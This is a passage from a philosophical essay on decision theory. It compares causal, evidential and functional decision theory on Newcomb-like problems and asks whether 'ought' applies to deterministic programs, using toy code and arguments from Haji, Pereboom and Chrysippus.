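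Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the left box. If your procedure outputs "left" on seeing the bomb, the simulation almost certainly did too, so there is almost certainly no bomb, and you save $100. Judged in advance, this policy has a one in 10²⁴ chance of killing you, so it is better than paying unless avoiding death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to you. But you are choosing after seeing the bomb, when you know that you will burn if you take the left box.

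MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act would give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. This seems hard to deny, but a defender of FDT will reject it whenever the code affects which situation the agent ends up in. Once in the city, Parfit's hitchhiker is certain that paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing. Anyone who thinks self-interest alone is reason enough for the hitchhiker to pay therefore rejects the principle.

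The usual defence compares someone who sees the bomb to a gambler who has just lost an extremely favourable bet, since the loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler can no longer withdraw the stake, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live. A defender has to say that paying would be wrong even after seeing the bomb, because the predictor almost always leaves a bomb for an agent that would pay.

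The answer also depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the predictor didn't test how you respond to a bomb, and an FDT agent that sees one can pay the $100. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking the left box does you no harm and saves the real person $100. But someone who cares only about their own fate would still take the right box, because that saves their life if they are real and makes no difference to them if they are the simulation.

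*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. A critic can accept this dependence and still object to taking the left box. MacAskill rejects the further step of choosing according to what the procedure would have led to in situations the agent knows it isn't in.

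He also asks why the agent's earlier probabilities should matter. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but have now tried both and prefer hummus, it would be silly to order avocado just because your earlier beliefs favoured it. FDT doesn't require that, because even by your earlier beliefs the best policy was to order whichever you turned out to prefer. Following that policy leads to the same order as using the new evidence. The two conflict in the bomb case because the predictor's action depends on how you would respond to the evidence.

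### Rewarding two-boxers

If we judge code by how well it does, we have to decide which situations count. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called "Newcomb's Revenge". The boxes look the same as before, but the demon who fills them has predicted what you would do in the original problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if you would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people disposed to one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people disposed to two-box leave with $1,001,000.

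Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair. They claim that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. In Newcomb's Revenge, the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, because both demons reward a disposition.

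In the original problem, the predictor has forecast the output that the agent is about to produce, but in Newcomb's Revenge nothing the agent outputs now has any connection with the million. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore explain why FDT doesn't lead the agent to choose badly in Newcomb's Revenge. This defends the agent's choice in each problem, but it doesn't show that an agent with FDT code will end up richer overall.

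An engineer who must build in one disposition for the original problem would want to know how often each demon turns up. If both demons predict perfectly, one-boxers earn more on average when the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of encounters. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that everyday life contains many problems like the original, because people give more to those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Another commenter replies that real people also care about each other, their reputation and doing the right thing, so such situations may not be Newcomb problems for them.

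Nobody has given a precise definition of a fair problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The rules refer only to acts, but that agent can never win, while agents with other theories can. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fair comparison would have each agent play against a copy of itself, but they don't know how to do this in general.

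### Advice about commitment

One way to reconcile the two sides is to read FDT as advice about what to commit to. We would then use CDT to judge which act is rational at the moment of choice, and FDT to decide which future acts to bind ourselves to, even if they will be irrational when the time comes. Someone who takes the left box and burns would be keeping a commitment that was extremely unlikely to harm them. This helps explain why anyone would take the left box, without claiming that the act itself is good.

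Schwarz agrees that if you know about Newcomb's problem before the prediction and can bind yourself to one-box, you should. But in his view, binding yourself turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. It will take one box without *deciding* to, and he thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box.

It is hard to say when a program is carrying out a plan and when it is deciding. A program that returns 1 because its author wrote "in Newcomb's problem, return 1" seems to be carrying out a plan. On McCarthy's account it doesn't choose, because it never compares its options. An FDT program does compare them, and returns 1 because it ranks one-boxing higher. If only the first program counts as bound, Schwarz still has to explain what is wrong with the second one's comparison.

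Yudkowsky and Soares reject the division between acts and commitments. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, because the predictor responds to the behaviour. They also expect a correct theory of rational choice to recommend its own use, but a CDT agent that foresees Newcomb problems would, if it could, rewrite its code to stop following CDT in them. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this and do not consider the change irrational.

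CDT and FDT disagree even about which commitments an agent should make. A CDT agent commits itself only when doing so will *cause* something good. Suppose someone copies a CDT program on Monday, and on Tuesday the program considers committing itself to cooperate with its copies. The commitment can influence copies made later but not Monday's copy, so the program will cooperate with the later copies and still defect against Monday's. It will also take both boxes if the predictor scanned it on Monday, even if she correctly foresaw everything it would think on Tuesday. An FDT agent would cooperate with Monday's copy and take only one box, because the copy's choice and the prediction depend on the same procedure as its own choice.

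To apply the commitment view, we also have to specify what the agent knows when it makes the imagined commitment. An agent that has already seen the bomb would commit to the right box, whereas one that knows only the rules would commit to the left. We could avoid choosing between these two states of knowledge by imagining a commitment made before the agent had learned anything, but it is unclear what the agent would then believe or which policy would look best to it.

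### A learning agent in Newcomb's problem

Researchers can also build agents and see how much they earn. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a small program that uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be somewhat wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possibility a probability and takes an average, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities. It then picks the policy whose worst case across those possibilities is best.

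In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a policy, which is a probability *q* of taking one box. The predictor, whose accuracy *α* is between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability *q*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). This probability equals *q* when *α* is 1, and 0.5 for every policy when *α* is 0.5.

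The average reward is $10 times the probability of a one-box forecast, plus $1 times the probability of taking both boxes. Raising *q*, the probability of one-boxing, increases this reward if 10(2*α* − 1) is more than 1, that is, if the predictor's accuracy *α* is above 0.55. The EDT formula gives the same threshold for these prizes. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2.

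Averaging over 1,000 episodes, Aryal and colleagues found that the agent consistently chose the best policy. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. They report that the same approach also did as well as possible in a version of the Death in Damascus problem and in a coordination game.

The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn about Newcomb's problem. It also had no unknown possibilities to guard against, so the worst-case rule seems to have made no difference. Any program that used the same formula to calculate each policy's average reward would have made the same choices. The test shows that the agent can represent a world that responds to its policy, which standard reinforcement learning doesn't allow for.

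The worst-case rule did make a difference in tests without a predictor. In one, the option with the higher reward carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in some simulated worlds. An ordinary Bayesian agent started out believing that 1% of worlds carried this risk. When 99% did, its median shortfall from the best possible result was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the Bayesian agent's belief was correct, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse, with a median shortfall of 39.6 compared with 0.4.

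Aryal and colleagues say that their agent finds the best action in Newcomb's problem "for the correct reason", whereas an EDT agent would take one box for a different reason. The scores can't show this difference, because an EDT agent would have earned just as much in this test. The researchers also don't report scores for EDT or CDT agents on it.

Scores can't settle the dispute over which act is rational, because the simulation's designers chose to have the agent compare policies before the boxes are filled. At an accuracy of 0.9, a one-boxing policy earns $7 more on average than a two-boxing policy. But in every episode, the one-boxing agent also leaves $1 in the transparent box after the predictor has already decided whether to fill the other one. A causal decision theorist accepts both facts and says that the second determines which act is rational.

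The scores are more useful to someone deciding which program to install. Installing a program is an act that happens before the prediction, so her choice of program causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she expects her program to face only predictors like this one, she should install a one-boxer according to CDT, EDT and FDT.

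## Does "ought" have any force for a deterministic program?

Someone who is deciding which program to install can easily make sense of the question of what she ought to do. It is less clear what the question means for a program that is already running, since its code and input settle what it will return. Here are two programs that play Newcomb's problem in Slepnev's function world():

```
def comparer():
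    payoff = {}
    for choice in [1, 2]:
        payoff[choice] = world_if(choice)
    return max(payoff, key=payoff.get)

def fatalist():
    if is_deterministic(fatalist):
        return 2              # "the answer is fixed anyway"
    return comparer()
```

The function world_if() computes what world() would pay if both of its calls returned the given choice. Using it, comparer() gets $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so it returns 1. The program fatalist() checks its own code for a source of randomness, finds none, and treats its answer as fixed. It therefore skips the comparison and returns 2, which pays $1,000.

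A causal decision theorist would replace world_if() with a function that holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. Her program would also return 2, but for a better reason than fatalist() does. Suppose there is no predictor, option 1 is a $10 bill and option 2 is a $5 bill. Her program takes the $10, while fatalist() still returns 2 and gets $5. Decision theorists of every kind would say fatalist() ought to have taken the $10.

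### Is there anything left to ask?

Some people think this "ought" makes no sense. Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Decision theory when you can't make decisions*, argues that Newcomb's problem describes an agent without free choice and then asks what that agent should choose. She compares this to asking what an already wired circuit should output. An earlier forum commenter makes the same complaint about the bomb case, where the predictor has already run a simulation of you. The commenter argues that the answer already exists, so the only sensible question is what she predicted, and that asking what code you should be running doesn't help, because the "should" is already in your code. Coelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, reports a related argument by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez that, on one reading, Newcomb's problem isn't a decision problem.

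Panickssery says you lack free will over an act if something can predict it better than chance, however hard you try to prevent this. If a friend predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow and you do, this doesn't show that you were unfree, because you weren't trying to prove him wrong. But suppose he bets you $100,000 that he can predict which side of the bed you will get out of, with more than 75% accuracy over a month, and he wins. Panickssery concludes that you weren't freely choosing the side, because you had a strong reason to be unpredictable but couldn't be.

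This test gives some odd results. With a coin on the bedside table, you could have flipped it and limited your friend's accuracy to about 50%, so by this test your freedom depends on whether you own a coin. Likewise, fatalist() would pass if its programmer made it choose at random, but it would be no better at choosing.

Panickssery applies the same idea to a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An algorithm that has watched people for years sorts them into groups of cooperators and groups of defectors. If everyone in a group cooperates, each gets $100. If only some cooperate, the cooperators get nothing and the defectors get $200 each. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything. Defecting never pays less, whichever group you are in, but the cooperators' groups end up with more money. Panickssery thinks a free person could behave like a cooperator for years and defect at the last moment. If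 we insist that the algorithm would have foreseen this, we are describing people who can't change what they are like at that point.

However, we can generally predict what someone will do and still say that she should act differently. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, imagines someone who knows that she has the character of a one-boxer. She can infer that there is money in both boxes, and Pruss thinks she should obviously take both, although she predicts that she won't. He finds nothing unusual in this, because people often foresee that weakness of will is going to stop them from doing the rational thing. One-boxers will reject his verdict about the boxes, but they can accept his point about weakness of will, since a smoker who is sure that she will smoke tomorrow can still think that she shouldn't.

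Panickssery also still uses the word "should." She says you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you get the chance before the prediction, though you will then have no choice left to make. Schwarz agrees about such commitments. But a deterministic program's commitment is also an output of its code, so someone with the code could have predicted it. If predictability makes it senseless to ask what the program should choose, then asking what it should commit to is senseless too.

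### Advice for the programmer

*Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter*, a reply to Panickssery, accepts that talking about choice "in the moment" is misguided when the predictor is perfect. But it argues that people also choose what kind of agent to be before the predictor arrives. Panickssery mostly agreed, and answered that discussions of decision theory often switch between these two choices without warning and that we shouldn't expect one theory to be best for both.

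Some defenders of FDT think that decision theory is only about what code to run. On this view, "fatalist() ought to return 1" means roughly that programs that return 1 do better in this situation. This "ought" is useful to anyone who writes or selects programs, and determinism doesn't make it less useful.

As Newcomb's Revenge showed, the ranking depends on which predictors are around. A commenter gives a version of Parfit's hitchhiker problem in which a predictor strands people in the desert on purpose and then demands a tenth of their income every year for saving them. The predictor has no reason to strand a CDT agent, because it wouldn't pay once it was safe.

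A more serious objection is that the agent doesn't choose its code. If fatalist() could ask what it ought to do, an answer meant for its programmer would be of no use to it. Telling it to choose better code doesn't help either, because it would have to make that choice with the code it already has. If it had chosen that code too, it would have done so with still earlier code, and so on. One forum commenter therefore suggests dropping the "should" and asking which type of algorithm gets the highest expected value, as evaluated by the same algorithm. This question has an answer, but Panickssery could accept the question too, because it is about which programs do well, not what any of them ought to do.

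People can change their habits, so a ranking of decision procedures might help someone who expects to meet a predictor next year. A program that can edit its own file could use the ranking in the same way. But editing the file is also an act that the program's present code produces. So to say that the program ought to edit the file, we need an "ought" that applies to a computation already running.

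### Reasoning that settles its own output

Nesov, who proposed the chicken rule, defends such an "ought" in the discussion of Panickssery's post. He points out that every working calculator must print 83 for 71 + 12, but the sum still determines the answer. He thinks an agent's algorithm determines its choice in the same way. The chips that run the algorithm and the predictors that model it must match its result, or they have failed to run or predict it. The agent is itself the algorithm, rather than something outside it that chooses which algorithm to run.

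Nesov also imagines copying a person's mind onto a computer. Her choices would then be as fixed as any other program's, but she would still go through the whole process of making up her mind. He concludes that choosing is that process, and that it never included an ability to choose otherwise in any sense that running on a computer rules out.

The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* takes a different view, that making a choice is really learning which possible world one lives in. This is partly right about comparer(), which doesn't have its answer until it finishes comparing. But the comparison also affects the answer, since without it comparer() might return something else or nothing. Someone who reads the answer in a log file afterwards also learns which world she lives in, but her reading doesn't affect the answer.

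Panickssery replies to Nesov that it would be meaningless to discuss whether the calculator *should* print 83 or 84. But if a calculator prints 84 when the correct answer is 83, its owner will say that it should have printed 83. She means that the calculator is supposed to give the correct answer, not that it was free to do so. We can say in the same sense that fatalist() should have taken the $10 bill.

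The calculator doesn't check its answer against anything, whereas comparer() works out what each output would lead to and returns the one that ranks highest. If we added a step that checked the comparison for mistakes, finding one could change the output. The standard would then help produce the choice, as well as let other people judge it.

Everyone agrees on what makes a sum correct, but decision theorists disagree about which choice is correct in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent could try the option it normally rejects once and see whether the result matches what it expected. A causal decision theorist who always takes both boxes expects to get nothing by taking one. If she takes one box out of curiosity, and the predictor foresees this, she gets a million dollars. She could propose a different test, in which some force unknown to the predictor chooses one box for her.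 The box would then be empty, as she expected. Yudkowsky admits that observation can't refute any of the theories, including his own, because the dispute is about the consequences of decisions that the agent doesn't make.

Both sides should recognize some mistakes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the predictor has filled the opaque box on 63 of 100 earlier occasions. A causal agent can press a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, at odds of 5 for 1. If the agent thinks there is a 63% chance that the box is full, it expects to gain $215 on average from the bet, so it presses the button. But the predictor has foreseen that the agent will take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the agent loses the $100. A causal decision theorist can agree that the agent ought to have considered its own predictability when estimating what was in the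 box.

### Determining the future without changing it

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to treat the agent and physics as two separate causes, because the agent is part of physics. In the case of comparer(), "the hardware determined the output" and "the comparison determined the output" describe the same events. Nesov's account may still raise the worry Yudkowsky is responding to, that the agent seems to contribute nothing if physics already makes the decision certain. Yudkowsky writes this worry as P(decision | physics) = P(decision | physics, agent), meaning that adding the agent can't make the decision any more certain.

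He also distinguishes determining the future from changing it. At 1:00 you notice that your credit card bill is unpaid and imagine interest charges tomorrow. You pay the bill, and at 1:02 you imagine a tomorrow without the charges. Your picture of tomorrow has changed, but tomorrow itself didn't first contain the charges and then lose them. A reader objected that nobody believes in changing the future in that sense. People may not believe in it on reflection, but the reasoning in fatalist() seems to depend on something like it, because the program treats the fact that nothing can change its output as a reason not to work it out.

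In *Good and Real*, Drescher similarly argues that our acts aren't futile even though we can't alter the future, because an act is futile only if the outcome would have been the same without it. From this he tries to derive an "ought". If an agent would achieve its goal if it acted a certain way, it has a reason to act that way, even if the act wouldn't *cause* the goal to be achieved. This gives comparer() a reason to return 1. Drescher extends the argument to morality. If I treat others as I would want them to treat me, then people who reason as I do would act the same way, so I have a reason to do it even when nobody will reward me.

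The first part of the derivation gives an agent reasons only in relation to goals it already has, and doesn't show that it ought to have those goals. The moral part works only between people who reason alike, as an FDT agent's cooperation does, and few strangers are likely to be that similar. Causal decision theorists would reject the derivation at an earlier step, since they deny that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it doesn't cause.

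### "Ought implies can"

Even if an agent's reasoning settles its choice, something else settled how it would reason. Given its code, fatalist() was always going to skip the comparison, and it seems unfair to demand the impossible. Philosophers call the principle behind this complaint "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Kant. Ishtiyaque Haji argues in *Deontic Morality and Control* (2002) that nothing is morally right, wrong or obligatory if determinism is true. Applied to a program, his argument runs roughly as follows:

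1. If a program ought to return 1, it can return 1.
2. If it ought to return 1, it would be wrong for it to return anything else.
3. If it would be wrong for a program to do something, the program can do that thing.
4. So if a program ought to return 1, it can return 1 and it can also return something else.
5. A deterministic program can return only what it does return.
6. So there is nothing that a deterministic program ought to return.

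Steps 1 and 5 alone imply that fatalist() has no obligation to return 1, because it can't, but they allow that comparer() ought to return 1. No program could then fail to do what it ought to do, which is a stranger result. Steps 2 and 3 avoid this by removing the obligation for both programs.

Haji defends step 3 by arguing that acts need the same kind of control to be wrong as they need to be obligatory. One could disagree, because the usual argument for "ought implies can" is that it's unfair to demand something an agent can't do, and no such unfairness arises if an agent can't help doing what it should. Susan Wolf defended a related asymmetry in 1980, arguing that people may deserve praise for good acts they couldn't have avoided but don't deserve blame for unavoidable bad ones.

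In *Reason's Debt to Freedom* (2012), Haji argues that practical reasons, like moral obligations, require that the agent could do otherwise. If that is right, determinism would remove the "ought" in "you ought to take the $10", even if the choice between boxes of money involves no moral obligation.

Compatibilists reply that "can" changes its meaning between steps 1 and 5. Step 1 seems obvious because of cases like the delivery robot with jammed steering, which has no duty to go right. The jammed steering would stop the robot even if its program selected "right". Nothing similar stops fatalist(). By McCarthy and Hayes's test, it can return 1, because if we put a 1 on its output line, only the opaque box is taken. Step 5 uses a stricter sense, in which a program can do only what follows from its actual code and input. In that sense, step 1 means that nobody ever ought to do anything except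 what they actually do, which is far from obvious.

Haji would answer that the distant past and the laws of nature limit an agent as much as jammed steering does. This is the conclusion of van Inwagen's consequence argument, so anyone unconvinced by it has no new reason here to give up "ought". Also, "ought implies can" is plausible only for demands. If a calculator can't print 83 because its chip is damaged, we can still say it should print 83.

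### A program that takes advice

So far nobody has told fatalist() that it is making a mistake. Suppose an adviser can send it a message:

```
def fatalist(advice):
    if is_deterministic(fatalist) and advice != "compare anyway":
        return 2
    return comparer()
```

The program is still deterministic, because the advice is part of its input. If it receives the message "compare anyway", it calls comparer() and returns 1. What it earns depends on whether the advice reaches both of the calls in world() or only the second one, which is the choice:

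| | No advice | Advice reaches both calls | Advice reaches only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **comparer()** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **fatalist()** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **a program that ignores advice and returns 2** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

All three programs are deterministic, but the advice makes a difference only to fatalist(). Telling a hard-wired circuit what to do is pointless, as Panickssery's comparison suggests, but this is because it has no input for advice. Determinism may even make advice more useful, since the adviser would have less influence over fatalist() if it responded to its messages at random.

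In the last column, the advice does harm. The predictor runs fatalist() without the message, forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The message then causes the program to take only that box. An adviser who knew this should have said nothing. If the predictor can also foresee what the adviser will say, the adviser faces a Newcomb problem too.

Fatalism can also serve as advice not to bother comparing options, and that advice can make a large difference to what a program earns. Suppose a program normally compares its options but can take arguments as input and act on them. If somebody sends it the argument that its answer is fixed anyway, and this leads it to skip the comparison and return 2, it earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, provided the predictor foresaw the message.

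### The lazy argument

The reasoning in fatalist() is very old. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Ancient philosophers called this the "lazy argument", because anyone who followed it would never do anything. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the argument because some events are fated only together with others. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it is absurd to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you did. The first two steps are therefore false,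 or at least don't follow from fate.

The program fatalist() makes the same mistake. Its code fixes its output, but this doesn't mean the output would be the same whether or not the program compared its options. If we delete the line that checks for determinism and the line that returns 2, the program calls comparer() and returns 1.

Panickssery also argues that an agent unsure whether its choice is predetermined should take both boxes, because what it feels it is choosing doesn't matter if an algorithm predetermines the choice, and taking both is better if nothing does. The first reason resembles the lazy argument. An algorithm predetermines what comparer() returns, but the comparison still matters, because a program that returns 1 gets $999,000 more than one that returns 2.

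Like the lazy argument, the usual argument for two-boxing considers two cases and recommends the same act in both. But a causal decision theorist can reject the lazy argument and still take both boxes, because calling a doctor can cause you to recover, while taking one box can't cause the million to appear. One-boxers reply that the choice can matter to what is in the box without causing it. Chrysippus's answer doesn't settle that dispute, since his example of the doctor involves an ordinary cause.

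A commenter on *Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter* describes a version in which a nearly perfect predictor tells you what you will choose. If the decision takes a lot of effort to work out, it may be rational to skip the work and do what the predictor said, depending on how it made the forecast. If it ran you without the announcement, and you weighed your options in that run, then the forecast is the result of your own reasoning, and copying it is as sensible as using a calculator. But if the predictor took into account that you would do whatever it announced, you are like the program follower(), and the announcement gives you no evidence about which option is better.

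Chrysippus also compared people to a cylinder on a slope. Someone has to push the cylinder to start it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, outside events prompt us to act, but our own character explains how we respond. A critic can correctly object that the cylinder didn't choose its shape, just as fatalist() didn't write its code. This objection bears more on whether anyone can deserve blame for what they do than on the lazy argument, which still fails.

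### Evaluation, advice and blame

The sentence "fatalist() ought to have returned 1" can be an evaluation, advice that came too late, or an accusation, and determinism affects each differently.

As an evaluation, the sentence means that returning 1 would have been better by some standard, such as the amount of money earned. The program need not have been able to return 1, just as the calculator with the damaged chip need not be able to print 83. Decision theorists disagree about the right standard for Newcomb's problem, but they would disagree just as much if the agent were random. It is harder to work out what would have followed from an output that the code rules out. People who rank whole programs can avoid this problem by running comparer() and fatalist() and comparing their earnings, but people who judge a single act can't, because fatalist() never returns 1 when run with the same code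 and input.

To influence a choice, advice has to arrive before the choice is made, and the recipient's output has to depend on it. A deterministic program can meet both conditions. Once the program has worked out its output with the advice included, more advice about that choice is pointless, as it is after any decision. But "you ought to have compared your options" can still be useful to a program that will keep the message and play again.

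Blame can be a way to change future behaviour. A parent who scolds a child, or a programmer who penalises a program's bad outputs during training, may only want to change what it does later, and this can work even if its behaviour is deterministic. Determinism threatens the idea that someone *deserves* blame for what they did, whether or not blaming them does any good. Pereboom thinks nobody deserves blame in this sense if factors beyond their control determine everything they do. He also accepts that determinism may rule out an "ought" used to demand a particular act from someone. But he keeps an "ought" used to recommend what would be best, which is enough for evaluation and advice.

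Haji's position is almost the reverse. He thinks determinism rules out obligation, but he doesn't think blame requires the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued for this in 1969 with a case in which someone is ready to force a man to do something wrong if the man shows any sign of hesitating. The man doesn't hesitate and acts entirely for his own reasons. He couldn't have avoided the act, but we would still blame him for it. On Haji's view, a person can be blameworthy because he *believes* he is doing wrong, even if nothing is actually wrong in a deterministic world.

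Few people would blame fatalist() on either view, mainly because the program can't understand a complaint and has no beliefs about right and wrong. Adding a random number generator would make it nondeterministic but no more blameworthy. People would probably blame the programmer who wrote the line that skips the comparison. If she lives in a deterministic world too, Pereboom would say that she doesn't deserve blame either, although she ought to fix the code.
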